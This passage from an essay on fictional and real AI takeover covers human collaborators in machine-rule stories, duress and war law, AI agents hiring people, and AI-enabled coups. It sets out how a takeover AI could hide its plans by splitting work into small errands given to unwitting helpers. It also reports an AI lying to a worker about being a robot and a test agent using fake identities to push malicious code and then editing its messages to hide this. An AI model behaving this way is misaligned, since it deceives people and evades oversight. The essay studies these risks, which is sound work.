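Another precaution is to keep people able to do the work by hand. Suppose maintaining staff and equipment for this costs 1 and reduces the loss from a late shutdown from 30 to 8. At a 10% chance of disaster, maintaining the fallback and shutting the machine down would take 9 in total, compared with an expected loss of 10, so the precaution is barely worthwhile. If new evidence raised the chance to 25%, the total would still be 9, while people without a fallback would face an expected loss of 25. But the spending on staff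 and equipment looks like waste in every year when nothing goes wrong. Skills also fade without practice. In 2013 the US aviation regulator advised airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automatic systems could weaken their ability to recover from an emergency.

Governments could require such precautions in essential services. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND paper, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience and risk management should be core parts of a country's strategy for competing in AI. On this view, a fallback helps a country compete rather than holding it back, although a company may still see it as a disadvantage if it expects its rivals to skip the expense.

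In his letter, Butler treats a shutdown that would do terrible damage as if it were impossible. In the spring of 2020, governments closed large parts of their economies within weeks because they thought the alternative was worse. They could do something similar with AI if they agreed that the danger was great enough. In the worked example, though, agreement is much harder to reach later on. Suppose some officials put the chance of disaster at 10% and others at 40%. If shutdown would do 2 units of harm, both groups want it. If it would do 30, the first group wants to leave the system on and the second wants to switch it off, and they have to settle their disagreement about the probability before anyone can act.

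## What is the moral position of the humans who serve the machine?

Winning machines often use people as slaves, as a source of power or, in Alquist's case, as a laboratory worker. Other people start serving during the war, in return for safety or comfort, or because they believe in the machine.

The moral status of these servants is easy to confuse with their culpability. They have moral status if they still count for their own sake, so that someone can wrong them. They are culpable if they deserve blame for what they did, given what they knew and what choice they had. A culpable servant can still have moral status. Cypher, who betrays his crewmates in *The Matrix*, deserves a good deal of blame, but torturing him would still wrong him.

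### Do the servants still count?

Philosophers disagree about what gives a being moral status, but the usual candidates are the capacity to suffer and the capacity to reason and choose. Neither usefulness nor freedom is among them, so people don't lose moral status by being enslaved or used as a power supply.

AM's captives are a harder case, because AM has altered some of them. Benny was a brilliant academic before AM gave him an ape-like body and wrecked his mind. Some readers of Immanuel Kant think full moral status requires the ability to reason, in which case Benny might have lost some of his moral status. But if it requires only the ability to suffer, Benny still has full moral status, and so does Ted after AM takes away his mouth.

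The people in the pods suffer much less. Most of them lead ordinary lives in a simulated city, so if only experiences matter, the machines do them little harm. But the machines deceive them about nearly everything, use their bodies without asking and could kill any of them at will. A slave with a kind owner is in a similar position, and the kindness doesn't make the slavery acceptable.

Saberhagen's berserkers call people who serve them "goodlife" and everyone else "badlife". The terms refer to people's usefulness to the berserkers, not their moral status. Because the berserkers mean to destroy all life, goodlife can expect to die later than others, but not to be spared.

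### How much choice do they have?

A collaborator is a human who helps the machine against other humans despite having some freedom to refuse. Several of the best-known servants don't fit this definition.

| Servants | What they do for the machine | What they know | What refusing would bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM's five captives | Suffer, which is all AM wants from them | Who holds them and why | The same torture |
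| People in the pods of *The Matrix* | Supply power | Nothing | They don't know there is anything to refuse |
| Prisoners in *The Terminator* | Load bodies into disposal units | What the units are for | Probably death |
| Alquist in *R.U.R.* | Looks for the lost formula | Everything | Little, since the robots need him alive |
| The "Grays" of *Terminator: The Sarah Connor Chronicles* (2008–2009) | Help Skynet, for example by teaching its machines to pass as human | That Skynet is exterminating people | Captivity or death |
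| Gaius Baltar in *Battlestar Galactica* (2003 remake) | Gives a Cylon agent access to defence computers; later signs an execution order | At first, not that she is a Cylon | At first nothing, later a bullet |
| Cypher in *The Matrix* | Hands over his captain and kills three crewmates | Everything | A hard life among friends |
| The Sect in Jones's *The Fall of Colossus* (1974) | Worships Colossus as a god | That Colossus rules by force | Probably little, since not everyone belongs |

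Alquist has nobody left to betray, although he resembles a collaborator in that he works for the side that killed his friends. The only people he might still wrong are the robots, who urge him to experiment on living members of their own kind. He also has far more power over them than they have over him, because they will die out without his help. If he deserves blame, it's for what he did before the revolt, as a senior employee of the company that made the robots. In the third act he blames everyone at the factory for that, including himself.

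Ignorance excuses a person who couldn't reasonably have known better. It fully excuses the people in the pods, and it largely excuses the title character of Saberhagen's early story "Goodlife", a man who was born aboard a berserker and knows only what it taught him. Baltar has a weaker claim. He doesn't know that his lover is a Cylon, and nobody could expect him to foresee the near-extermination of humanity. But he knows he is letting an unauthorised person into his people's defence system, so he is guilty of recklessness, even if not of treason.

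How much blame a servant deserves also depends on what they believe. In the Tel Aviv zone of *Reign of Steel*, the AI controls its slaves with robots built to look like angels, and human preachers tell the slaves that their suffering is a test of faith. Slaves who believe this are victims of fraud, and preachers who believe it are partly victims too, but a preacher who knows what the angels are is helping to keep other people in slavery. It isn't always clear from the stories whether a preacher knows. The Sect's members know what Colossus is and what it has done, so they can't plead the same ignorance as the slaves, though worshipping a tyrant is a much smaller offence than denouncing a neighbour to it.

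### Does a threat excuse them?

Lawyers distinguish a justification, which makes an act right, from an excuse, which leaves the act wrong but frees the person from blame. Most treat duress as an excuse. The statute of the International Criminal Court accepts duress as a defense if someone acts under a threat of imminent death or serious bodily harm, does what is necessary and reasonable to avoid the threat, and doesn't intend to cause a greater harm than the one they are trying to avoid.

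The prisoners who load bodies for Skynet pass this test easily. The people they carry are already dead, and refusing would only get the prisoner killed too. But a Gray who trains machines to slip into human hideouts may help kill dozens of people with each successful machine. Under the court's rule, fear for his own life doesn't excuse that, although many people in his place would probably do the same.

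Baltar's execution order is closer to a real case. He is president of a settlement under Cylon occupation, and he signs the order while a Cylon holds a gun to his head. In 1995 Dražen Erdemović, a young soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, helped shoot hundreds of unarmed men near Srebrenica. He said his superiors told him to shoot or line up with the victims. In 1997 the appeal judges of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal ruled three to two that duress can't fully excuse a soldier who kills innocent people, but can reduce the sentence. Erdemović eventually got five years.

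Antonio Cassese, one of the two judges who disagreed, thought duress might be a full defence if the victims would have died whatever the accused did. On that view, Baltar's guilt depends on whether the Cylons would have shot the prisoners without his signature. They have the guns, so they probably would have. But they want his signature to make the killing look like an act of the human government, so refusing would have some value even if it saved nobody.

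Primo Levi, an Italian chemist who survived Auschwitz, doubted that outsiders should pass such judgements at all. In *The Drowned and the Saved* (1986), he describes a "grey zone" of prisoners who did some of the camp's work in return for food or a few more months of life. His most extreme example is the Sonderkommandos, prisoners whom the SS forced to run the crematoria and usually killed later. Levi asks readers to think about these men with pity and rigour, but to suspend judgement. He also insists that most of the guilt belongs to those who built the system, and that confusing murderers with their victims is a moral disease.

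Levi's essay fits Skynet's prisoners almost exactly, and James Cameron surely had the camps in mind, since one survivor has a number that the machines burned into his arm. The essay gives Baltar a weaker defence. Levi also writes about Chaim Rumkowski, whom the Germans put in charge of the Łódź ghetto and who came to enjoy ruling it. He finds extenuating circumstances for Rumkowski but doesn't absolve him. In the grey zone, blame depends on how much choice a person had, so the idea is not a general pardon. Rumkowski and Baltar had more choice than a prisoner forced to work at a furnace.

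### Cypher and the experience machine

Cypher betrays his captain voluntarily. He is tired of the cold, the bad food and taking orders, so over a simulated steak he offers to hand the captain over to Agent Smith, one of the programs that police the simulation, in exchange for a new life inside it. He wants to be rich and important and to remember nothing about the real world.

The philosopher Robert Nozick described a similar offer in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his thought experiment, scientists can connect your brain to a machine that gives you any experiences you like, and you believe they are real while you are connected. Nozick thought most people would refuse, and he gave three reasons. We want to do certain things and not just experience doing them, we want to be a certain kind of person, and we want contact with a reality that people didn't make. If he is right, a good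 life needs more than pleasant experiences.

Cypher would disagree, and he isn't obviously being irrational. In a study published in 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's question by asking students whether they would leave their present life if they learned it was a simulation. When the scenario said that in real life they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 13% wanted to leave. When it said nothing about their real life, 54% did. Many people's answers seem to depend on what they are used to and on how bad the alternative is, and Cypher's alternative is a cramped ship and a war.

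But Cypher is a villain because of what he does to his crewmates, not because he chooses illusion. Nozick sets aside duties to others by supposing that everyone else can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after them. Cypher's crewmates depend on him and don't want to go back. Even if he is right that a simulated steak is better than real gruel, he has no right to sacrifice their lives for it. He could at least have asked them to let him go back alone, though they might well have refused, since he could then have told the machines what he knew.

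### May the resistance kill them?

In *The Matrix*, Morpheus tells Neo that they are trying to save the people still connected to the system, but that until those people are freed, they are part of the system and therefore enemies. Neo and Trinity later shoot their way through a building full of security guards. The guards are real people who have no idea whom they are protecting, and when they die in the simulation, they also die in their pods.

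Morpheus's reasoning would fail under the law of war. Civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under guidance the International Committee of the Red Cross published in 2009, an act counts as direct participation only if (1) it is likely to cause military harm, or death, injury or destruction to protected people and objects, (2) it causes that harm directly, and (3) its purpose is to support one side against the other. Carrying ammunition to a gun position counts, but making it in a factory does not. A driver who doesn't know there is a bomb in the truck is still protected, as is an involuntary human shield.

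By these rules, nobody may attack the people in the pods for supplying power, which is even less direct than making ammunition. Self-defence is a weak justification for killing the guards, who shoot back, because Neo and Trinity started the fight. A better justification is that the machines are interrogating Morpheus for codes that would let them destroy Zion, and killing some guards could be a lesser evil than losing a city. But the crew could also protect the codes by disconnecting Morpheus, which would kill him. Tank, the ship's operator, is about to do this when Neo decides to attempt a rescue. Zion could have been saved with that one death, so the guards die because Neo wants to save his friend as well.

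Agents make the problem harder because they can take over the body of anyone connected to the simulation. When Trinity shoots an agent on the roof, the man whose body it was using dies. Nozick called such a person an innocent threat. In his example, a third party throws a man down a well at you, and he will crush you unless you kill him first. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that you may kill him to save yourself. Michael Otsuka replied that you may not, because the man has done no more to deserve death than a bystander has. Thomson's view and most people's intuitions support Trinity, but nobody in the film raises the question.

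The Terminator series is harsher with collaborators, who at least know what they are doing. In one episode of *The Sarah Connor Chronicles*, two resistance fighters who have travelled back in time capture a collaborator, or "Gray", named Charles Fischer, along with his younger self, who hasn't yet done anything wrong. They threaten the younger man until the older one confesses, then kill the older man and let the younger one go. They understand that guilt depends on what a person has done, but they threaten an innocent man to establish it, and they execute a prisoner without a trial, which the laws of war forbid however guilty he is.

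*Battlestar Galactica* explores the question in the most depth. During the occupation, the resistance sends a suicide bomber to a graduation ceremony for human police who work for the Cylons. After the survivors escape, a secret court of six people condemns collaborators and puts them out of an airlock. One of the dead, Jammer, had joined the police and helped arrest his neighbours, but had also freed a woman whom the Cylons were about to shoot. The court nearly kills Felix Gaeta, Baltar's assistant, before learning that he was the resistance's informant. The new president then announces a general pardon. When Baltar later stands trial, the judges acquit him three to two.

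The series makes a practical case against summary justice as well as a moral one. People who help an occupier often help its victims too, but this is hard for outsiders to see. Any real resistance to an AI would face the same difficulty, perhaps more so if people had been helping the AI without knowing it.

### Ted's killings

At the end of "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", Ted kills his companions because AM can keep them alive for ever but can't bring them back from the dead, so death is their only escape. These deaths differ from all the cases above because Ted isn't punishing his companions for serving AM or trying to weaken it.

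When starvation drives Benny to attack another captive, Gorrister, Ted takes the opportunity to kill both men with a spear of ice. Ellen understands what he is doing and kills Nimdok. Then Ted kills her. Her part in the plan is some evidence that she wanted to die, but the three men did not get to choose. Ted thinks her last expression might have been one of thanks, though he can't be sure, and he badly wants it to be true.

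Killing someone without asking is normally among the worst wrongs. In Ted's defence, he had seconds to act, asking would have alerted AM, and his companions had already endured 109 years of torture with no prospect of rescue. It's hard to think of stronger grounds for presuming consent. But Ted's judgement may be unreliable. He claims that AM has left his mind alone and that the others hate him for it, and a man whose mind AM had damaged might say the same. If he was wrong about the others, he killed people who might have preferred to live.

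I think the first case is stronger, though the story leaves room for doubt.

He gains nothing by it himself, since he knows that AM will take its revenge on whoever is left.

### Would a real AI need human helpers?

An AI that runs on someone else's computers can't rent a warehouse in person or carry a parcel, so Karnofsky and Vermeer both think it would have to get people to help. Automated factories and robots would reduce this need, but only once they exist in large numbers.

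An AI could recruit people who would work for pay without asking questions, or who would believe a false story about who was employing them. It might also persuade people that its plans were good for them, or find people who already think that AI should succeed humanity. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk that succession by AI is inevitable and that people should prepare for it instead of resisting. Expecting or even welcoming such a future is very different from helping an AI seize power, but someone who holds this view would have less reason to refuse.

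Human helpers are also a weakness for the AI, because any of them might talk. Suppose an AI needs 100 helpers who know what they are part of, and each has a 2% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. With 20 helpers, it would be about 67%. But if the AI splits the work into errands so small that each helper has only a 0.1% chance of noticing anything wrong, it could use all 100 and have about a 90% chance of staying hidden. Deceiving people is safer for the AI than recruiting believers if it can divide the work that finely.

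JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary by an Iranian lawyer, gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to find out a person's daily routine. The agent pays one worker to note when someone leaves a certain building, another to photograph an address in the afternoon, and a third to see which car is parked outside a house at night. Only the agent and its user can see how the tasks fit together. Criminal liability generally requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, so the workers may have committed no crime. The user may not have either, if the agent added an illegal step that the user never wrote or foresaw.

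These workers are closer to the people in the pods than to Cypher. Like Baltar, they have less of an excuse as the signs that something is wrong become harder to miss. A worker has reason to worry about lending out an identity document, but not about photographing a shop front.

### Who works for AI agents now?

The lawyer was writing about a real website, RentAHuman, which two software engineers launched on 1 February 2026 as a marketplace where AI agents could hire people for tasks in the physical world. According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, its homepage included the line "AI needs your body". By mid-2026 the platform claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups.

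It is much less clear how many of the employers are AI agents. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 tasks publicly listed on 20 February. Of these, 99 were posted through software connections, but people can use these too, so this doesn't prove that an AI decided anything. Automated programs could also have posted some of the others through the ordinary website. All 99 were labelled "human" on the platform, so workers had no reliable way to tell what kind of employer they had.

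By 31 May the labels had changed, but they did not make things much clearer. For *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) had people read and classify 779 tasks, all but one from RentAHuman; two rival marketplaces had only one listing between them. The platforms labelled 676 of the employers as human and 72 as agents or bots. Tasks from the supposed agents more often required physical action, proof of location or repeated checks (75% against 55%). But those tasks came from only 20 displayed names, and YeckehZaare treats the difference as something to test rather than a finding. More than half of the 779 listings were already cancelled.

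Individual accounts also suggest that the website was more publicity than labour market, at least in its first months. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter who worked on it for two days in February and earned nothing. In March an AI agent supposedly hired a man in Mexico to release a captured lobster into the sea. According to Antena 3's Romanian news report *A apărut platforma unde roboții angajează oameni*, human operators supervised the whole errand, and the man said he had not received his money although the system showed a payment.

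Even so, some of the work was harmful. Mehta and Deshkumar found tasks that involved fraudulent accounts, impersonation and fake social media activity. Twelve tasks were for reconnaissance or verification, like the errand in the lawyer's example, though there is no evidence that any of them were part of a larger plan. The median price across all listings was $25 per worker. Simple screening rules that the researchers wrote afterwards would have flagged 52 of the 303 tasks, only one of them wrongly.

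People have more regular jobs at Andon Market, a San Francisco shop whose manager is an AI agent called Luna. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Luna hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs, the company running the experiment, formally employs them and guarantees their pay. Luna later dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna had forgotten its own attendance policy and had to be told to look it up. Profile.ru's *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека* adds that Luna first recommended a formal warning, and chose dismissal only after a manager at Andon Labs asked whether the shop was the right place for him.

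One of Luna's remaining workers said he found the arrangement repellent but stayed because he needed the job. His reason shows how an AI could recruit people who don't support it. Selling groceries for an AI harms nobody, and needing a wage isn't duress in the legal sense. But if an AI offered to pay for harmful work, people with few other ways to earn a living would find it hardest to refuse.

### Deception and devotion

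An AI has deceived a worker at least once in a test. In 2023, researchers checking GPT-4 before its release had it get a worker's help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight. A researcher carried out the model's steps in the browser, so it was far from acting alone.

By July 2026 agents needed no such help. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing several models on a hacking challenge, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, one agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody questioned the change in public, the agent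 edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless, but the maintainer refused the code.

AISI found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most came from one sustained effort by a single agent. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge by permitted means, but it also misbehaved in runs without that mistake. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and it doesn't yet know how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people and not characters in a test. Outsiders can't yet check much of this. Scientific American reports that the institute declined its interview requests, although METR is due to carry out an independent review.

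If the trick had worked, the maintainer would have made a mistake, perhaps a careless one, but would not have been a collaborator. Ordinary code review was enough to stop it, which also counts against the idea that a clever AI can talk anyone into anything. However, AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being alert.

Some people help a chatbot because they are attached to it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users protested, saying they had lost a friend or partner, that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. Nothing suggests that the model organised the protest. The following month, Adele Lopez's essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI* collected cases of users who posted manifestos on behalf of chatbot personas and shared prompts meant to recreate those personas elsewhere. She found the cases by searching online forums,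 so they can't show how common this is. The users may also have been leading the chatbots as much as following them.

Users devoted to a chatbot persona come closest to the Sect in *The Fall of Colossus*, although Colossus rules the world and a chatbot persona disappears when its company withdraws the model. Posting a manifesto does little harm. A user's devotion would matter more if they had access to something valuable, such as the computers that run the model, and believed that the persona was a friend whose life was at stake.

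### People who use AI to seize power

A person might also use AI to take over a country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). In such a coup the AI serves its user, rather than the user serving the AI, so the user is to blame in the ordinary way.

Like Kulveit and colleagues, they worry that AI could replace people who might refuse an order. Coups have always needed many such people, and they describe three ways a coup could happen without them. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal only to him. Someone inside an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty that survives when the government or the army adopts them. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking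 or designing weapons.

This is dangerous because a plot with fewer human helpers is easier to keep secret. If each person has a 98% chance of keeping the secret, a plot that needs 100 people will probably leak, but if AI systems do most of the work and it needs only five, it has about a 90% chance of staying secret. Davidson and his colleagues want developers to build AI systems that refuse to assist a coup, let outsiders inspect them for hidden loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several institutions so that no small group controls them.

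An AI-enabled coup could turn into an AI takeover if the new ruler lost control of the systems that put him in power. By then he would have dismissed the soldiers and officials who might have helped him resist the AI. He is still in charge only if the AI would stand down on his order, and he might not find out until he gave it. If it would not, he has been helping the machine without knowing it, like Baltar at the start of the war, but with far less excuse, because he set out to take power from everyone else.

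## Whose fears do the stories express?

In most of these stories, the machine starts out as a servant, so many scholars read its revolt as a story about servants and the masters who have good reason to fear them. Others see in it a fear of industrial workers, oppressive governments, or the harm that technology companies do. Some of these readings have better evidence than others, and a single play can support several of them.

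### Four hopes and four fears

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 fictional and nonfictional works and sorts the hopes and fears in them into four pairs. Each pair matches something people hope AI will do for them with a fear that comes with it. The table adds a story for each pair.

| Hope | Matching fear | A story with both |
|---|---|---|
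| Immortality: AI helps people live much longer | Inhumanity: people lose their identity and become more machine than human | The Cybermen of *Doctor Who* (from 1966) replaced their failing bodies with machinery and lost their feelings |
| Ease: machines do the work | Obsolescence: nobody needs people any more | In Williamson's "With Folded Hands", robots do everything and people sit idle |
| Gratification: AI satisfies people's desires, for example as a perfect friend | Alienation: people prefer machines to each other | In the film *Her* (2013), a lonely man falls in love with his computer's operating system |
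| Dominance: AI gives its owners power over others | Uprising: AI turns that power on its owners | In *The Terminator*, Skynet attacks the country it was meant to defend |

Control links the hope and the fear in each pair. Robots that do all the work are a blessing if people can tell them to stop, but Williamson's characters can't. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal's *Scary Robots* describes dominance as a way to protect the other three hopes, since people who have long lives, leisure and pleasure will want to defend what they have.

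Dominance and uprising belong together because the same strength makes both possible. A weapon gives its owner dominance only if the enemy can't stop it, and then the owner may not be able to stop it either, unless the owner has some special way to control it. AM could turn on all of humanity because it was powerful enough to fight two superpowers. The pair leaves out the people being dominated, who have reason to be afraid even if the machine never rebels. In *R.U.R.*, the robot soldiers kill 700,000 people in the Balkans while they are still obedient.

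Gabriel Recchia found some support for the importance of control by analysing film subtitles. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) reports that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring theme in films about AI in his dataset of more than 100,000 subtitles. Recchia later complained that films get the details wrong. In his example, cited in Henrickson's (2020) review of the essay collection *AI Narratives*, a real system throws a pancake to keep it in the air as long as possible, whereas in films circuits malfunction and robots rebel.

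In *Orga is not Mecha* (2023), the literary scholar Teresa Heffernan argues that categories as general as the four pairs leave out the history and culture behind each story, and that Cave and Dihal ignore the differences between fiction and nonfiction by grouping them together. This criticism is fair if the aim is to understand one work. The pairs explain why a powerful servant is frightening, but not why audiences in 1921 found this particular servant so easy to imagine.

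### Slaves, serfs and workers

Čapek's brother took the word "robot" from the Czech *robota*, whose older root, *rab*, means "slave", according to The MIT Press Reader's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’*. Serfdom officially ended in Bohemia only in 1848, as Engelsberg Ideas' *Karel Čapek’s robots took on a life of their own* points out, so a few of the oldest people in Prague when Čapek's play opened had been born under it.

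In *Enslaved Minds*, a chapter of *AI Narratives*, Dihal (2020) compares *R.U.R.*, the film *Blade Runner* (1982) and Jo Walton's Thessaly novels with the history of slave revolts. She argues that people who have lived in ease have usually done so by making an underclass work for them. Strong machines raise a moral problem only when they have minds, and they might then be as justified in breaking free as human slaves were. Henrickson quotes her as saying that the uprising stories "reflect much older accounts of intelligent people being used as tools".

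Much in *R.U.R.* supports this. Helena first visits the factory on behalf of a League of Humanity that wants to free the robots, much as an abolitionist might have visited a plantation. Radius, a robot, tells her he doesn't want any master. But Čapek sets the revolt in the owners' drawing room, where the audience waits with the owners while the robots surround the house. The audience therefore feels a slaveholder's fear, even though the robots have a slave's reasons to revolt.

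American slaveholders had a real revolt to fear. In 1791 enslaved people rose up in the French colony of Saint-Domingue. They defeated French, Spanish and British forces and founded Haiti in 1804. *Revolt Against the Robot Revolution*, a critic's essay from Everything Is Horrible, says stories of robot rebellion have long channelled white anxieties about slave revolts. The historian Dustin Abnet, quoted by the blog (Roughly) Daily, found that in the most common American robot story of the 1920s and 1930s, white men regained authority over robots "who should be their slaves". The connection was sometimes explicit, as in 1930, when the Westinghouse company exhibited a robot with dark rubber skin and overalls and called it Rastus, a name from minstrel shows.

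The same events can also make a hopeful story. In *Will AI Remember the Days of Slavery?*, Mudede (2024) interprets "Clear", a 1983 dance track by the Detroit duo Cybotron, as a celebration of machines taking over the world and erasing everything human. Listeners who have never felt included in "everything human" might not see this as a loss.

Audiences in the 1920s were more likely to think of strikes than of plantations. The manifesto in *R.U.R.* begins "Robots of the world!", which echoes the *Communist Manifesto*. Higbie writes in *Why Do Robots Rebel?* that the play appealed to widespread fears of ("or hopes for") a rebellion by industrial workers. Higbie uses reviews, cartoons and photographs from the mainstream, labour and radical press, which are better evidence of what the play meant to people at the time than the script alone.

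Heffernan blames the factory. She thinks Čapek invented the robot to expose a false idea of progress, in which faster production is always better and the owners grow rich while workers lose their jobs. Čapek himself didn't single out anyone to blame. He wrote in London's *Saturday Review* in 1923 that the play was partly a comedy of truth, in which characters with opposite ideals are each right in their own way.

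These readings of *R.U.R.* are compatible, since serfs, slaves and factory hands all worked for someone else's benefit. They also fit Zero One and the robots of *Sea of Rust*, but not Colossus, which never asks for freedom or complains about its work, and behaves like a ruler from the day it goes online. The essay on *Everything Is Horrible* praises Benjanun Sriduangkaew's novel *Machine's Last Testament* (2020) for connecting its machines with the oppressors instead of the oppressed. Jones had done something similar with Colossus in 1966, so this is a second tradition and more than a recent correction.

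### How the feared machine has changed

*R.U.R.* opened in Prague on 25 January 1921, the month after a general strike. The left wing of the Czechoslovak Social Democrats had called the strike, and the authorities had put it down by force, killing several strikers. Čapek had published the play before the strike, so the strike can't have inspired it, but it helps explain why a plot about workers seizing a factory seemed urgent to the audience.

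Higbie finds that by the 1930s, with unemployment high, people mostly pictured robots as metal machines that took workers' jobs. Their earlier worry that factories were turning workers into robots had given way to a worry that factories wouldn't need workers at all.

By the time of *The Terminator* (1984), the machine people feared was a military computer. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence command had shown a massive Soviet missile attack because a training exercise had somehow got into the live system. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and the alarm was over within minutes. Skynet, the computer in the film, is roughly what the American system would have been without officers to check it.

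In *The Matrix*, which came out in March 1999, the enemy is the system that everyone lives in. Companies and governments were then spending more than $300 billion, by most estimates, to fix old software that might fail on 1 January 2000 by mistaking the year for 1900. Nobody knew exactly which systems would fail or what else would fail with them. The film draws on cyberpunk, a kind of science fiction about computer networks and the companies that own them. Anna McFarlane, another contributor to *AI Narratives*, argues that cyberpunk is about the present, in which people are already parts of a system they can't fully understand.

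In the newest stories, the makers train the machine and don't fully understand it. Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, acquires its aims in training rather than from a programmer's instructions. Microsoft had a similar but much milder problem in February 2023 with Sydney, the hostile character that its new Bing chatbot sometimes became. No faulty line of code caused the behavior, so the company couldn't fix it by deleting one. About ten days after the launch, it limited conversations to five questions each.

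This sequence is less neat than it looks, because it uses one work to represent each period. Forster wrote about a worldwide network as early as 1909, and the rebellious servant of 1920 reappeared in 2003 as B1-66ER. The old fears seem to have persisted alongside the new ones.

### Is the machine only a metaphor?

Isabella Hermann, a political scientist who writes about science fiction, thinks fictional AI is often a way of talking about people. In *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia* (2024), she accepts that Skynet and the ruling machine of *The Matrix* reflect a fear of technology, but says they also stand for oppressive systems of government in which opposition is impossible. She points out that people run the world government in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), but an AI called Indra runs it in the 2020 television version. She expects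 that if somebody filmed Franz Kafka's *The Trial* today, the court that prosecutes Josef K. without telling him why would become an AI too.

Hermann also quotes the novelist Kim Stanley Robinson, who wrote that "Science itself is the artificial intelligence we fear will take over". In *Beware of fictional AI narratives* (2020), she describes *Ex Machina*, a 2014 film about a robot that escapes from its inventor, as a story about suppression and deception. A viewer who treats it as a forecast learns little about real AI and misses its ideas about men and women. She therefore thinks it can be a problem when science communicators use such plots to warn the public about AI.

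Heffernan goes much further and traces the idea of a machine takeover to people who took a joke literally. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, wrote in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*. Butler had explained in the preface to the second edition that the machine chapters were an example of a "specious misuse of analogy". Heffernan believes that people in the AI industry who sincerely fear rogue machines are displacing their guilt about the damage their industry does to society and the climate.

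Her history is interesting, but an idea that comes from a satire can still be right. Besides citing Butler, Turing argued that thinking machines would not die and could improve by talking to each other. Her claim about guilt is hard to test because she says the guilt is unconscious, and proving it would not make AI any safer. *AIgemony* (Bahrami, 2025) makes the more modest point that talk of humanity losing its dominance may draw attention away from the people and companies who have power now. Researchers could check this by measuring how much attention newspapers and parliaments give to each subject.

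A metaphor can also identify a real danger. SFRA Review's *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) argues that fiction lets people examine in public a fear that would otherwise seem too far-fetched for a fair hearing, and then decide whether it is credible or can be dismissed. The metaphors Hermann describes also have something in common with the literal danger. A government that nobody can oppose and an AI that nobody can control are both frightening because nobody can correct them. If an AI ran such a government, as Indra does, the two fears would be the same.

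Governments have already come close to Kafka's court with very simple software that wasn't trying to dominate anyone. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's automated Robodebt scheme sent hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients unlawful demands for money. It estimated their fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income, and people often had to find years-old payslips to prove that they owed nothing.

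*From Monsters to Mazes* (2024) likewise proposes *The Trial* as a better guide to generative AI than *Frankenstein*, because Kafka's novel shifts attention from a struggle for domination to how a system can widen people's choices while reducing their influence.

Other parts of the slavery metaphor don't carry over to AI. A slave who revolts has usually suffered and wants to be free, so a story modelled on slavery leads its audience to expect resentment from an AI. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, however, showed little interest in people. It is a separate question whether a story can be evidence of how likely a danger is.

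### Outside the English-speaking world

Cave and Dihal based their four pairs on English-language Western stories, although the word "robot" came from a play from Prague. They later edited *Imagining AI* (2023), a collection about how people elsewhere have pictured intelligent machines.

The contrast that writers often draw between Western fear of robots and Japanese fondness for them calls for caution. They explain the fondness by Shinto beliefs or by Osamu Tezuka's comic-book hero Astro Boy, a robot child who protects people. In *Imagining AI*, Hirofumi Katsuno and Daniel White are suspicious of this contrast because claims about a special national character can also serve political purposes. Tezuka's own work is another reason to doubt it. In the "Future" volume of his series *Phoenix*, which he began publishing in 1967, computers govern humanity's last cities, and two of them quarrel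 and start a nuclear war that destroys all the cities.

Soviet writers also created both kinds of robot, which Anton Pervushin's chapter divides into evil and funny. Aleksey Tolstoy reworked Čapek's play as *The Revolt of the Machines* in 1924, under a government that officially approved of workers' revolts.

In an old Chinese story from the *Liezi*, a powerful man is more dangerous than the machine. A craftsman shows King Mu a singing, dancing figure so lifelike that the king takes it for a man. When it winks at his concubines, the furious king wants to execute the craftsman, who takes the figure apart to prove that it is only leather, wood and glue. Bing Song, another contributor, argues that Chinese philosophical traditions make AI seem less threatening because they don't set humans so far above the rest of nature. That may describe some philosophers well, but it doesn't necessarily describe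 every Chinese novelist or filmgoer.

Stories also cross borders. Poynton notes in *From R.U.R. to Westworld* that *R.U.R.* soon reached London, Tokyo and New York. Later Japanese and American robots therefore share an ancestor, which makes it hard to separate differences between countries from differences between authors, periods and genres.

### What a reading can't measure

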